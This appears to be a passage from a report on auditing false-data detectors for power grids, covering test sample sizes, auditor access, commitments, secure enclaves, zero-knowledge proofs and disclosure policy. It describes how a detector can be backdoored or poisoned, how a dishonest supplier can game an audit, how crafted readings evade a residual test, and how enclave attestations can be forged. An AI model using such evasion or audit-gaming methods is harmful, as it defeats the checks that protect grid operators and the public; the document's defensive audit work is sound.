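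Testing several kinds of attack also increases the chance that a detector passes a test by luck. If a detector misses exactly 1% of each of five kinds, the chance that it passes at least one of the five tests is about 22%. Using 459 examples of each kind reduces this chance to about 5%.

An auditor needs far more data to check the false-alarm rate. To show with 95% confidence that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one in 100,000 normal windows, the auditor must run it on about 300,000 normal windows without a false alarm. This takes about seven hours if the detector judges a million windows a day, or about seven months if it judges one a minute.

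All of these figures are valid only if the examples are independent, and windows from a single staged attack are not. The auditor should stage attacks at different times of day and under different grid conditions, and vary the target and the size of the false readings. Likewise, seven hours of normal data from one quiet afternoon would be poor evidence of how often the detector raises false alarms during maintenance.

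The calculation also doesn't account for an attacker who adapts. It estimates the miss rate for attacks drawn in the same way as the auditor's examples, while a real attacker looks for attacks that the detector misses. Suppose an auditor checks the residual test on the toy grid by changing each of the three readings by a random amount, up to 10 in either direction. The residual test would miss only about one such attack in 1,700, so it would catch all 299 about 84% of the time. Yet an attacker who knows H can change the readings by c, c and 2c, and they will pass the test as easily as unaltered readings do. More random examples would measure the miss rate for random attacks more precisely, but the attacker could still get past the test. The auditor therefore also needs tests that adapt to the detector, which are easier to design with deeper access.

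### The argument over black-box audits

The current debate about how much access auditors need largely began with Casper, Ezell and colleagues' *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They point out that an AI system has far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place. When a black-box test finds a failure, it reveals little about the cause.

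An auditor who has the model's weights can use gradients to search directly for inputs that fool the model. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Such access helps auditors aim tests at likely weaknesses and trace failures to their source. Google, however, told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code.

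An auditor can get deeper access to a detector without receiving a copy of it. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run white-box tests remotely on the developer's servers, or work in a secure room on site, with legal duties of confidentiality like those of financial auditors. In another arrangement, the auditor gets full access to a mock model and mock data, writes tests on those, and sends the tests to the developer to run on the real system. This would suit grid companies well, because an auditor could write an attack generator for a public test grid and the company could run it with its real layout without showing the auditor that layout.

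*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access works for any type of model, shows how the system behaves, and carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since the minimum may not be enough. It is harder to determine which claims require deeper access.

*AI Integrity* (2026) concludes that black-box tests are unlikely to find some backdoors, which are deliberately planted triggers that make a model misbehave. For example, if an attacker has poisoned a detector to ignore any attack that contains a rare pattern, random tests will probably never include that pattern. The paper recommends combining white-box tests with audits of the training data. However, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access to the internals, code and training data of leading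 AI systems remains very limited and depends on the developer's discretion.

Goyal and colleagues measured the trade-off in November 2026. They trained small neural networks as auditors, then varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make, and how much of the audited model they could access.

In one task, the auditor estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups of people. More queries and a larger auditing network generally helped more than deeper access to the model. In another task, the auditor had to detect when a developer had secretly returned the model's answer to a different input. When the auditor saw only yes-or-no answers, it did no better than chance, however many queries it made. Also seeing the model's raw score and internal layers improved detection, although the middle of the three layers added almost nothing.

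The classifiers in these two tasks had only five inputs, so they were at least as simple as most grid detectors. A miss rate, like a difference between groups, is an average over a model's outputs, so more test attacks will probably improve the estimate more than access to the weights would. Checking whether a supplier has returned the detector's real verdicts is closer to the second task, in which black-box access failed. But the auditor can solve that problem by controlling where the detector runs, without looking inside it.

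Deeper access didn't always help. In a third task, detecting lies by language models, auditing networks with full access scored 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lie they had not trained on, and more access sometimes lowered the score. An auditor who studies a detector's internals using familiar attacks could likewise do worse on new ones.

Black-box tests are good enough for measuring a grid detector's average miss rate on a defined set of attacks. For claims about a determined attacker, Casper and colleagues have the stronger case that auditors need more access. The difference between black-box and fuller access matters less for grid detectors than for large language models, because an auditor who can make enough queries can build a good copy of a small detector and design attacks on the copy. An attacker with the same test account could do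 this too, so unlimited black-box access protects the detector less than the name suggests.

### Committing to a detector before the test

A supplier could pass an audit with one detector and install another. It could also adjust the detector after seeing the test. A cryptographic commitment prevents undetected changes without revealing the detector:

1. The supplier puts the model weights, alert thresholds, data-preparation code and assumed grid layout into one file.
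2. It adds a long random number and computes a hash of the whole file.
3. It gives the hash to the auditor and keeps the file secret.
4. Later, anyone with access to the file can compute the hash again and compare.

If the supplier changes even one threshold, the hash will no longer match. Finding a different file with the same hash is computationally infeasible. The random number protects values that someone could otherwise guess. If a threshold lies between 0.01 and 10.00, for example, an attacker with a hash of the threshold alone could try all 1,000 possibilities. *zkSTAR* (Ramanan, Yamana and colleagues, 2025) uses random numbers in its commitments because estimates of a grid's condition also fall within predictable ranges.

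The supplier has to commit to its model before it sees the test data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how a dishonest supplier could exploit seeing the data first. The researchers trained a model that scored over 99% on the audit data but under 30% on fresh data from the same source. The cryptographic proof was sound, because the model really was accurate on the audit data. Proving that the agreed training procedure had been followed wouldn't have helped either, because they followed that procedure on manipulated data. Six of the nine published auditing schemes they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable.

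Their remedy is for the supplier to commit to its detector before the auditor draws fresh test data, and then to prove the result. Fresh data matters for grid detectors because researchers reuse the same few public datasets. Even an honest supplier may get an inflated score on one of them after years of tuning its detector on it. Once a supplier has seen the auditor's test data, the auditor shouldn't reuse it to test the next version.

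Luck and colleagues also give sample sizes for tests that allow some errors. With 10,000 examples, an auditor can be 99.9% sure that a passing model's error rate is no more than four percentage points above the agreed limit. This conclusion is much weaker than the one from 299 attacks without a miss, because their formula works for any error rate and gives a looser bound than necessary when the rate is very low.

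### Testing in a secure enclave

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists three guarantees an enclave is meant to provide. Confidentiality means the hardware encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the machine's operator never has. Integrity means the operator can't tamper with that memory. Attestation means the hardware signs a statement identifying the software that started in the enclave, so someone elsewhere can check it before sending secrets.

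Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit around these guarantees. Adapted to a grid detector, it would work like this:

1. The supplier commits to its detector. The auditor and the supervisor agree on the test code, and the auditor prepares fresh test data.
2. The enclave starts from software that everyone can inspect, and creates a new encryption key. The hardware signs an attestation that covers the software and the key.
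3. The supplier and the auditor check the attestation. The supplier then encrypts the detector for the enclave, and the auditor encrypts the test. Neither can read the other's files.
4. The software in the enclave checks the detector's hash against the commitment and runs the test. It releases only totals, such as the number of misses for each kind of attack.
5. The hardware signs a record that links the hashes of the detector, test code and test data to the result. The auditor stores this record in a tamper-evident log.
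6. When the detector goes into service, it runs in another enclave that loads it only if its hash matches the log.

Because the supplier never sees the test data, the auditor may be able to reuse some of it. The auditor should still release only coarse totals, since a supplier that could submit many versions would gradually learn about the test by comparing their scores.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that tested a language model with 8 billion parameters. Running the test in the enclave raised the cost on ordinary processors from $2.61 to $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of text). A small detector needs far less computing, so most of the expense would be engineering.

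The last step is harder on a grid, where a detector may run on an old substation device that has no enclave. An inspector can compute the hash of the installed files, but needs trusted tools to do it, because compromised software could report the expected hash while running something else. The company can also record the live detector's inputs and verdicts, then rerun a random selection of the inputs through the audited version. If the two versions disagree on at least 1% of windows, a random sample of 299 windows has at least a 95% chance of including a disagreement. A sample of that size wouldn't reliably catch a substitute that differs only on very rare inputs.

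### How enclaves fail

Security researchers have broken several of the enclave designs an auditor might use, and some of the attacks compromise the test result as well as the supplier's secrets. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device, built from $159 of parts, that interferes with a server's memory. Someone who controls the server's software and has brief physical access to install the device can forge attestations on Intel's TDX. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that lets an operator who controls the server's software read or change protected memory, or forge attestations, without physical access. *SKYFALL* is another software attack on AMD processors that can extract data from enclaves.

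Software updates can fix some weaknesses, but manufacturers don't promise to stop every attack. After researchers disclosed an earlier attack on server memory, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said that the company planned no fix because physical attacks were outside the product's scope.

Even a genuine attestation may not identify the machine at the other end of a connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. In the attacks he studied, a user checks a legitimate server but ends up sending encrypted data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of linking the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attacks.

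An audit is safer on a machine in a data centre that neither the supplier nor the auditor controls. If the supplier runs the machine, it has a motive to forge a good result and the physical access to try. If the auditor runs it, a dishonest employee of the auditor could try to extract the model. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that tightly guarded data centres resist physical attacks better, because the attacker has to reach the machine. The parties should also delete the detector from the enclave as soon as the test ends.

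Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on enclaves from different manufacturers. Matching results would be harder to forge, but each extra enclave gives an attacker another chance to steal the model and test data. For a grid detector, repeating only a small part of the test may be better.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a detector's results

A zero-knowledge proof lets the supplier keep the model on its own machine without requiring the auditor to trust that machine. The supplier's software translates the detector's calculations into a set of equations in which the weights are hidden values. It produces a proof that the equations hold for the committed detector, the auditor's test data and the claimed verdicts. The auditor checks the proof with public software. If a claimed verdict differs from the committed detector's output, it is computationally infeasible for the supplier to produce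 a proof that passes.

The company can keep the inputs secret too. On the toy grid, it could commit to its three readings and prove that their residual is below 0.24 without revealing them.

Researchers have been applying such proofs to power grids for several years. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Approach for Verifying the Computational Integrity of Power Grid Controls* (2022) proposed attaching a proof to each control setting, so the receiving device could check that the sender had calculated the setting correctly.

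Ramanan and colleagues' system, zkSTAR, is closer to an audit of a detector, since it lets a utility prove to a regulator that it ran its false-data detector honestly. The detector predicts the next measurements from its previous estimate, compares them with the actual measurements, and applies a chi-squared test to the difference. The utility commits to the model in advance and saves what it needs for a proof as the detector runs. If the regulator later asks about a particular period, the utility proves that each estimate followed from the one before and that the reported alarms followed from the test. This prevents the utility from secretly swapping in old estimates or suppressing an alarm.

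However, a utility can produce a valid proof even when its detector misses an attack. zkSTAR's guarantee assumes that the measurements reaching the detector are statistically close to the true ones, and it excludes slow attacks that require control of equipment for weeks or months. If false data fits the model well enough to pass the chi-squared test, the utility can prove that its detector raised no alarm. zkSTAR could therefore show that a utility hadn't hidden a warning, but the regulator would need separate tests to find out how well the detector works.

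*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to training. The provider commits to its data and weights, proves that it trained the model on that data, and can then answer questions about either with further proofs. A supervisor could ask whether a detector's training data included any records from the weeks when an intruder was in the network, though the reliability of the answer would depend on whether those records were dated correctly.

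*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) tested a similar check for water plants that train a detector together without pooling their data. Each plant proves that its data obeys agreed physical rules. The proof takes 12 seconds to generate and 0.29 seconds to check, but it covers only 32 of every 1,024 rows. If 10 of the 1,024 rows broke the rules, the sample would miss all of them about 73% of the time. The system also doesn't yet prove that a plant used the checked data for training.

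The most interesting recent result deals with part of the problem of adaptive attackers. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, built a system called PANDA that proves local robustness. For a classifier f and an input x₀, this means that

f(x) = f(x₀) for every x in which no value differs from x₀ by more than ε

If x₀ is an attack that the detector catches, the proof shows that no further change of up to ε in each reading can hide it. Random testing can't show this because it tries only some of the possible changes. The guarantee covers one starting attack at a time and doesn't cover changes larger than ε. It also covers combinations of readings that could never occur on a real grid, so a detector might fail the check because of an attack nobody could carry out.

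PANDA has other limits. It reveals the number and size of the network's layers, although a supplier could disguise these with dummy layers. It can fail to certify a robust model. The current implementation also leaves out some steps needed to make it fully zero-knowledge. Zhong and colleagues estimate that including them would increase the proving time by a small constant factor.

### Whether grid detectors are small enough

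Proof times depend heavily on model size. The table combines results from Zhong and colleagues, *Bionetta* (2025), *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The results come from different machines, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Proof system | Model | What one proof covers | Time to generate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
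| Bionetta | LeNet5, a small image classifier | One output | 3.75 seconds |
| ezkl | LeNet5 | One output | 535 seconds |
| PANDA | Two layers of 128 neurons | Robustness around one input | 20–23 seconds |
| PANDA | 2.9 million parameters | Robustness around one input | 226–334 seconds |
| zkPyTorch | VGG-16, an image classifier with about 15 million parameters | One output | 2.2 seconds |
| zkPyTorch | Llama-3, 8 billion parameters | One token of text | 150 seconds |
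| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | One run of the model | 388 seconds |

Proofs are still difficult to produce for large models. In tests reported in *zkComposer* (2026), a system called zkGPT running on 192 processor cores took 148 seconds to produce a proof for 64 tokens, which the language model had generated in less than a tenth of a second.

Many grid detectors are tiny by comparison. One with 100 inputs and two layers of 64 neurons has about 11,000 parameters. At the speed of Bionetta's LeNet5 proofs, proving its verdicts on 299 attacks would take about 19 minutes. Hiding the detector's weights might take longer, because Bionetta is designed mainly for proofs on a user's own device, where the secret is usually the input rather than the model. At the speed of ezkl, which zkSTAR uses, proving the verdicts would take 44 hours, which is slow but feasible for an annual audit. Proving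 robustness around each of the 299 attacks with PANDA would take about two hours on one processor core.

The false-alarm rate is less practical to prove. Proving the verdicts on 300,000 normal windows would take 13 days at 3.75 seconds each, and about five years at ezkl's speed. Proving every verdict of a detector that reads data 60 times a second is not feasible. An enclave is better suited to long recordings of normal data, while proofs are most useful for a few hundred staged attacks or a disputed alert.

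The choice of proof system also depends on the type of model. *Toward Web 4.0* describes a proof system for neural networks with memory, which some grid detectors use. *ZKBoost* (2026) proves that XGBoost models and random forests, both common in grid research, were trained correctly, and adds dummy branches to hide the shape of the trees. Its largest dataset had 40,000 records with 54 features, a realistic size for a small detector.

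The main obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs is now engineering. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied offered zero-knowledge proofs of AI outputs as a product. A supplier would have to translate its data-preparation code as well as the model, because a proof about the model alone wouldn't reveal a bug that removes the altered values before they reach the model. Each time the supplier retrained the detector, it would also have to update the commitment and, with zkSTAR, repeat a setup procedure. For most companies, an enclave in a neutral data centre is the easier choice today. Proofs make sense when the two sides can't agree on a host, or when a forged result would be especially dangerous.

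### An audit plan for a false-data detector

Suppose a grid company is considering a detector that reads measurements and warns control-room operators about false data. The supplier claims the detector misses fewer than 1% of each of five kinds of attack: random changes, replayed old readings, changes that fit the grid's physics, slow changes, and attacks hidden by missing readings. Most published detectors could not meet a 1% limit, especially for changes that fit the physics. If the company can accept 5%, the audit needs 90 examples of each kind instead of 459.

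1. **Commitment and documents.** The supplier commits to the detector and provides a list of its inputs, a description of how it divided its training and test data, and its own measured miss and false-alarm rates. If the inputs couldn't reveal a false reading, the audit ends here and the detector fails. If they could, the auditor goes on to black-box tests.

2. **Black-box tests in an enclave.** The auditor writes attack software on a public test grid. The company supplies its real layout and recordings in encrypted form, and the enclave releases only the number of misses and false alarms. The test uses 459 fresh attacks of each kind and several months of normal data, including maintenance. A detector with any misses hasn't met the 1% standard, and the company can reject it or send it back without seeing more. If it passes and analysts will use it only to study events afterwards, the audit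 can stop. If operators will act on its warnings, a pass justifies adaptive tests, because an attacker would have more reason to study the detector.

3. **Adaptive tests in the enclave.** The test software can now use the detector's scores and gradients to improve its attacks, but these never leave the enclave. Before starting, the parties agree on how large the altered readings may be and how far the detection rate may fall, for example by no more than 10 percentage points. If the detector stays within the limit, the auditor has no reason to see its code. If it doesn't, the supplier can try to fix it and submit a new version with a new commitment. Deeper access is justified only if the failure suggests a particular cause that more tests can't confirm.

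4. **A limited review on site.** If changing a reading never changes the detector's score, the data-preparation code may be discarding that reading, so the auditor reviews that code. If the detector misses only attacks that contain a particular pattern, someone may have poisoned it, so the auditor examines the training records that contain the pattern. The review takes place on the supplier's computer, and the auditor takes away written findings but no files. A supervisor demanding source code under the AI Act would also have to meet that law's conditions.

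5. **A check of the installed detector.** The company compares the installed files with the commitment and reruns 299 randomly chosen live windows through the audited version. It repeats this after every update. A planned update needs a new commitment and new black-box tests before installation. If the hash or any verdict differs without an explanation, the company stops relying on the detector's warnings until it finds out why.

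## Deciding what to disclose and to whom

An audit produces a list of attacks that the detector misses, and the grid company then has to decide who should see it. The supplier needs the list to fix the detector, and other utilities with the same product could use it to protect themselves, but an attacker could use it to choose an attack that would go undetected. Security specialists debated such decisions long before power grids had computers.

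### The case for openness

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works, and that its users should be able to change the key easily. Engineers call this Kerckhoffs's principle, and signed software updates follow it.

The principle is a reason not to rely on keeping a detector's design secret, because contractors, former employees and buyers may learn it. Attackers can also discover a flaw on their own, as in the Karlsruhe experiment on Siemens controllers, or benefit from one by accident, as with the network detector that read only message headers. Keeping that detector's list of inputs secret would mainly have hidden the flaw from people who could have pointed it out.

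Another argument for disclosure is public accountability. Households can't choose a different grid, and they suffer the blackout if its defences fail. In *Fifth Declaration of Michael Mabee*, a filing in a lawsuit against the US energy regulator FERC, Mabee (2025) argues that American customers unknowingly pay for utilities' security penalties, and that Congress and the public can't judge the regulators if they don't know who broke the rules.

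### The case for secrecy

Kerckhoffs's principle works well when the secret is easy to replace, but a detector's learned decision boundary isn't. A new cryptographic key has nothing in common with the old one, whereas replacing a leaked model may take weeks, and the new model may still have many of the old one's weaknesses.

Grid data are worse still, because a leaked substation diagram could help an attacker long after the company has replaced the detector.

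Openness may also bring fewer benefits for these detectors than for popular software, which many programmers can inspect and users can often update within a day. Few outsiders have both the skill and the grid data to examine a specialised detector, and a utility has to test an update before trusting it.

Kerckhoffs's principle is good advice for designers, who should prefer defences that depend on replaceable secrets, such as meter keys. It doesn't imply that a company whose detector depends on a fixed secret should publish that secret.

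### Where the two sides disagree

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) tried to explain how experts could believe both that "there is no security through obscurity" and that "loose lips sink ships". The model distinguishes four situations by how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
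| --- | --- | --- |
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source: publish | Information sharing: tell selected defenders |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain: publishing does little harm | Military and intelligence: keep secret |

Supporters of open source tend to assume that attackers already know the information or will soon find it, and that outsiders will help with repairs. Military planners assume that the enemy would learn something new and that few outsiders would help. Each policy makes sense if its assumptions are true, so the disagreement is largely about facts, and those facts may differ from one file to another.

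In Swire's model, the effectiveness of a hidden defence also depends on how well it works against a first attack, how many attacks there will be, how much attackers learn from each one, whether they share what they learn, and how quickly the defender can change the defence. The model uses high and low ratings instead of numbers. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) cites surveillance as an example where, according to Swire, secrecy greatly helps the defender.

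Keeping a detector's design secret is much more useful when its alerts stay inside a control centre and attackers can't buy the product, because an intruder may never find out what triggered an alert. If the supplier sells the same product to anyone, an attacker can buy a copy and test attacks on it repeatedly. A company should therefore find out who else can get the product before it spends much effort on hiding the design.

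The security researcher Dave Aitel objected to Swire's conclusion that cybersecurity and physical security don't necessarily differ. Aitel (2004) pointed out that people can tell whether someone stole their chair today, but they may not know whether someone hacked them. This is a serious problem for any plan to replace a detector after a leak. Retraining might take three weeks, and the company won't start until it learns that someone has copied the model.

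*A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire's follow-up article, treats the effects of disclosure on security and competition as largely independent. A supplier with a poor miss rate has a commercial reason to hide it even if publishing the figure would barely help an attacker. The grid company should therefore ask what an attacker could do with the information before accepting a supplier's claim that it is confidential.

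### What happened in three leaks

Leaks from supervisors and suppliers test both arguments. From 23 to 26 January 2024, an intruder had access to a remote-access device for the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA used to collect security information from chemical plants. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* lists what the intruder may have been able to see, including vulnerability assessments, site security plans, and personal details of people the government had checked for terrorist links. The plans could describe a plant's alarms, barriers and cybersecurity controls.

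CISA found no evidence that the intruder got beyond the device or took any data. The agency had encrypted the information and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach. It still notified organisations representing more than 100,000 people, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

CISA's (2024) letter to companies covers information submitted between June 2007 and July 2023, so some of it could have been more than 16 years old. The letter is dated 20 June, almost five months after the intrusion. CISA had to ask the companies to contact the people it had checked, because it had never collected their addresses.

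In 2013, FERC staff identified the country's most critical substations and simulated what would happen if they failed. The press obtained some of the findings in early 2014. Associated Press' *Gov't says report on power grid threats mishandled* (2014) recounts one finding, reported by the Wall Street Journal, that a coordinated attack on just nine substations could cause cascading outages across the country.

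A senior FERC official had written that the study would make "a very nice road map" for attackers. The chairman who ordered it later told investigators that it drew on public sources and was meant to check reports from 1981 and 2012 on the country's readiness for attacks on the grid. He said he had wanted companies to see the results so they could protect their substations. He denied releasing specific information but acknowledged discussing the general vulnerabilities with at least one journalist.

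The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015) found FERC's controls "severely lacking". People had taken parts of the study out of the building on a laptop and a portable device without proper permission. FERC collected 106 non-disclosure agreements, but some officials saw the study without signing one.

Experts initially thought the study might contain classified information. The Energy Department later ruled that it didn't, partly because the worst outcomes depended on several unlikely failures at a time of peak demand. Officials also worried that classifying it would stop them from sharing it with the utilities that needed to act. In Swire's terms, this was a case for information sharing, but FERC shared the study without proper controls. Nobody appears to have traced an attack to the leak.

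A contractor caused another leak in 2016. SecurityWeek's *US Energy Firm Fined $2.7 Million Over Data Security Incident*, which cites the penalty notice from the grid standards body NERC, reports that more than 30,000 of a utility's records were online for 70 days without a password. They included network addresses, server names and information about critical equipment. The utility paid the penalty even though its contractor had made the mistake.

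NERC's notice didn't name the utility. In August 2018 the Wall Street Journal identified it as Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), as Mabee (2019) recounts in a letter to a Senate committee. A researcher had found PG&E data online in 2016, and the company called the data fake before admitting that a supplier had exposed its records. Again, no publicly known attack used the records.

### Whether to name utilities that broke the rules

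PG&E's anonymity was normal, as NERC had stopped naming violators of its cybersecurity standards in July 2010. E&E News' *Grid regulator hits utility with record $10M fine* reports that the company facing the next record penalty was also unnamed. After requests for names increased in 2018, FERC staff released some names when they thought doing so would not endanger the grid, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC and NERC Issue Joint White Paper on Notices of Penalty* (2019).

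In 2019, staff at FERC and NERC proposed publishing each violator's name, the standard it broke and the penalty, while keeping the details private. A year later, after receiving 77 sets of comments, they recommended ending even the redacted notices. Tyson Slocum of the consumer group Public Citizen called this "a complete 180", according to Utility Dive.

Mabee sued for the names. By January 2025, FERC had released 141 of them and withheld 1,349. Its decisions don't look very consistent. NERC reported two companies on the same day in 2010 for breaking the same standard on staff training and access, and told FERC that both had fixed the problem. FERC released one company's name in 2019 but refused in 2021 to release the other's.

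In a letter to Mabee, FERC (2020) relied on an exemption for law-enforcement information that could endanger someone's life or safety, and on the law that protects critical infrastructure information. Mabee replies that the companies fixed every violation more than five years ago, and that an attacker looking for targets would find NERC's public register more useful, since it lists 1,744 companies and their functions. The US nuclear regulator names those who violate its rules. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

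For old violations that companies have fixed, Mabee has the better argument. A company's name without technical details gives an attacker very little, and customers have a strong interest in knowing it. FERC's position is more reasonable for recent violations, particularly if an earlier notice has already described the weakness. Either the name or the description may be harmless alone, but an attacker with both could learn where to go and what to try. The 2019 proposal to publish the name and withhold the description was a sensible approach for new notices.

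The lack of known harm from the three leaks is only mild evidence for openness. Attackers don't usually explain where they got their information, and owners may not notice a theft because copying a file leaves the original in place. The cases are better evidence about how leaks happen. A supervisor or contractor held the files, and the failures were fairly ordinary: a vulnerable remote-access device, careless handling of a study, and a database without a password. But we can't use these cases to estimate how likely a leak is, because nobody has counted the similar files that stayed safe.

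### When an audit is worth the risk of a leak

A rough calculation can still help. Suppose a detector misses 5% of attacks when it works as intended, 40% if it has a hidden flaw, and 60% if its design leaks to attackers. There is a 30% chance that it has the flaw. Without an audit, the expected miss rate is

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 40% = 15.5%

An audit would find and fix the flaw, but has a probability p of leaking the design. The expected miss rate then becomes

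(1 − p) × 5% + p × 60% = 5% + p × 55%

The audit lowers the expected miss rate if the chance of a leak, p, is below about 19%, the point at which p × 55% equals the 10.5 percentage points that the audit saves. If the chance of a flaw is only 2%, the audit saves 0.7 points, so the chance of a leak must be below about 1.3%.

These figures are illustrative, and the calculation behind them makes both favourable and unfavourable assumptions. It assumes that the audit always finds the flaw, that the fix works, and that the design can't leak in any other way. It also assumes that after a leak, every attacker has the design and the company never replaces the detector. The table shows how changing one assumption affects the limit.

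| Assumption | Limit with a 30% chance of a flaw | Limit with a 2% chance of a flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 19% | 1.3% |
| The audit finds the flaw only half the time | 11% | 0.6% |
| The company restores the 5% miss rate three months after a leak, averaged over a year | 76% | 5% |

The last row assumes that the leak happens at the start of the year and that the company notices it. It shows that a company that can replace a detector quickly can accept the risk of much more outside scrutiny than one that can't.

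The number of copies matters too. If each copy of the design had an independent 1% chance of leaking, the company could justify at most 21 copies if the chance of a flaw were 30%, but only one if it were 2%. The 30 copies in the earlier example of a supplier with customers in 10 countries would be too many in either case.

Many published detectors turned out to rely on timestamps or ignore the values that attackers change, so a new detector that nobody independent has examined could easily have a serious flaw. A thorough audit is probably worth a modest risk. Once the detector has passed, another audit of the same version is less likely to find anything, so the company should insist on safer access, such as a test in a secure enclave. A major update would raise the chance of a flaw again.

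The calculation leaves out how much damage each missed attack does. A leaked design would mostly help skilled attackers, who may also be the most able to cause a blackout. If an attack missed because of a leak would do twice as much damage on average as one missed because of the flaw, a company should accept only a considerably lower probability of a leak.

### Choosing an audience for each item

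Much of the argument about disclosure goes away when people consider each part of a detector separately. Replying to Swire's article in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, Byrden (2004) noted that supporters of disclosure don't recommend disclosing everything. The table suggests a default for each item. "Operators" means grid companies that use the detector or are seriously considering it, and "supervisors" includes independent auditors working under equivalent confidentiality rules.

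| Item | Default | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The detector's purpose, how the supplier tested it, and who audited it | Publish | Lets outsiders judge the claims and gives attackers little |
| Overall miss rate and false-alarm rate, with the range of attacks tested | Publish | Lets buyers compare products without showing which attack works best |
| Names of companies with old violations that they have fixed | Publish | Serves accountability and reveals no current weakness |
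| List of inputs, and miss rate for each kind of attack | Share with operators | Shows them which gaps to cover, but would help an attacker choose a method |
| Warnings about unfixed flaws | Share with operators | They need to act before a fix is ready |
| Full test reports, with examples of missed attacks | Show only to supervisors | Needed to check the results, and close to a set of instructions |
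| Alert thresholds, logs and detailed explanations | Show only to supervisors | Useful for investigating a failure, but also for staying below the threshold |
| Source code and model weights | Withhold until someone shows a specific need | Running the detector can answer most questions |
| Training data and grid layout | Withhold until someone shows a specific need | Stay useful to attackers for longest |

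The law may require more than this, for example when a European supervisor asks for the training data of a high-risk detector. The company can still propose that the supervisor inspect the data without taking a copy.

The overall miss rate is the most debatable item to publish. If 50 utilities use a product, an attacker learns little from the figure about any one of them. When only one utility uses it, the figure describes that utility's defences, and the supplier might publish only whether the detector met an agreed limit. A customer list and test results, like a violator's name and its weakness, are more dangerous together, so suppliers should keep them separate.

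The substation study got into the press despite more than 100 signed agreements. A company should therefore assume that anything it sends to every operator may leak, and send operators only what they need to protect themselves.

A request for a withheld item should state which claim the requester wants to check, why less sensitive evidence wouldn't be enough, who would see the item, and when they would delete any copies. The supplier has a commercial interest, so it shouldn't have the final say. A grid company could require in its contract that an independent expert settle disputes within, say, 10 working days.

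Supervisors can also publish their findings in general terms. FERC staff released lessons from their 2026 cybersecurity audits in October. According to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, the lessons covered the access AI tools have and new power generation that was running before its owners had registered it. A similar report on detectors could warn that several of them ignored the values inside messages, without naming the products or the utilities.

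### Handling vulnerability reports

Someone who discovers how to evade a detector needs a safe way to report it. With ordinary software, researchers often use coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the supplier privately, give it time to prepare a fix (commonly 90 days), and then publish. Fixing a detector may take longer, because the supplier has to retrain and retest the model before each grid company tests and installs it.

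The supplier should send every customer an early warning that identifies the affected versions, describes the problem broadly and suggests a temporary measure, such as a second detector or a manual check of certain readings. Only the people working on the fix need to see the attack itself. The grid company should tell its supervisor if the flaw could affect safety.

Some flaws have no quick fix. For example, a detector that reads only message headers will keep missing altered values until the supplier redesigns it. Existing customers should hear about this first, but future buyers also need to know. Publishing the limitation would lead some attackers to alter values, but attackers who already do so benefit from the gap even if they don't know about it. In this case it seems better to publish once customers have had time to add another defence.

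A deadline is still useful when a fix is slow, since a supplier without one may put off expensive work. If the supplier doesn't respond, the researcher should contact the national cybersecurity agency before going public. Suppliers can make good reports more likely by publishing a contact address and promising not to sue people who test their own copies of the product in good faith. They should make clear that this promise doesn't permit tests on a live grid.

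If attackers are already using the flaw, the normal timetable is too slow. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a product's maker to send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability. A trained model's blind spot may not always count as a vulnerability under that law, but a sensible supplier would report it anyway and warn its customers the same day.

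### How long to keep the files

The longer a supervisor keeps a file, the more chances it has to leak. At a constant 1% risk per year, a file kept for 16 years has about a 15% chance of leaking. CISA's encryption may well have protected the old chemical-plant records, but the agency would have had less to worry about if it had kept fewer of them.

FERC keeps treating infrastructure information as non-public after its five-year protection lapses, until an official decides otherwise, according to the rule quoted in Mabee's filing. This prevents accidental publication, but it also means that information can stay secret after the reason for secrecy is gone, because nobody reviews it.

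For a detector, reasonable periods might be:

- An auditor deletes models, code and recordings within 30 days of signing the report, unless there is a dispute about it.
- A supervisor deletes its copies when the case and any appeal end, and reviews open cases every year.
- The supplier keeps examples of missed attacks for as long as it supports the product, because a later version might bring an old flaw back.
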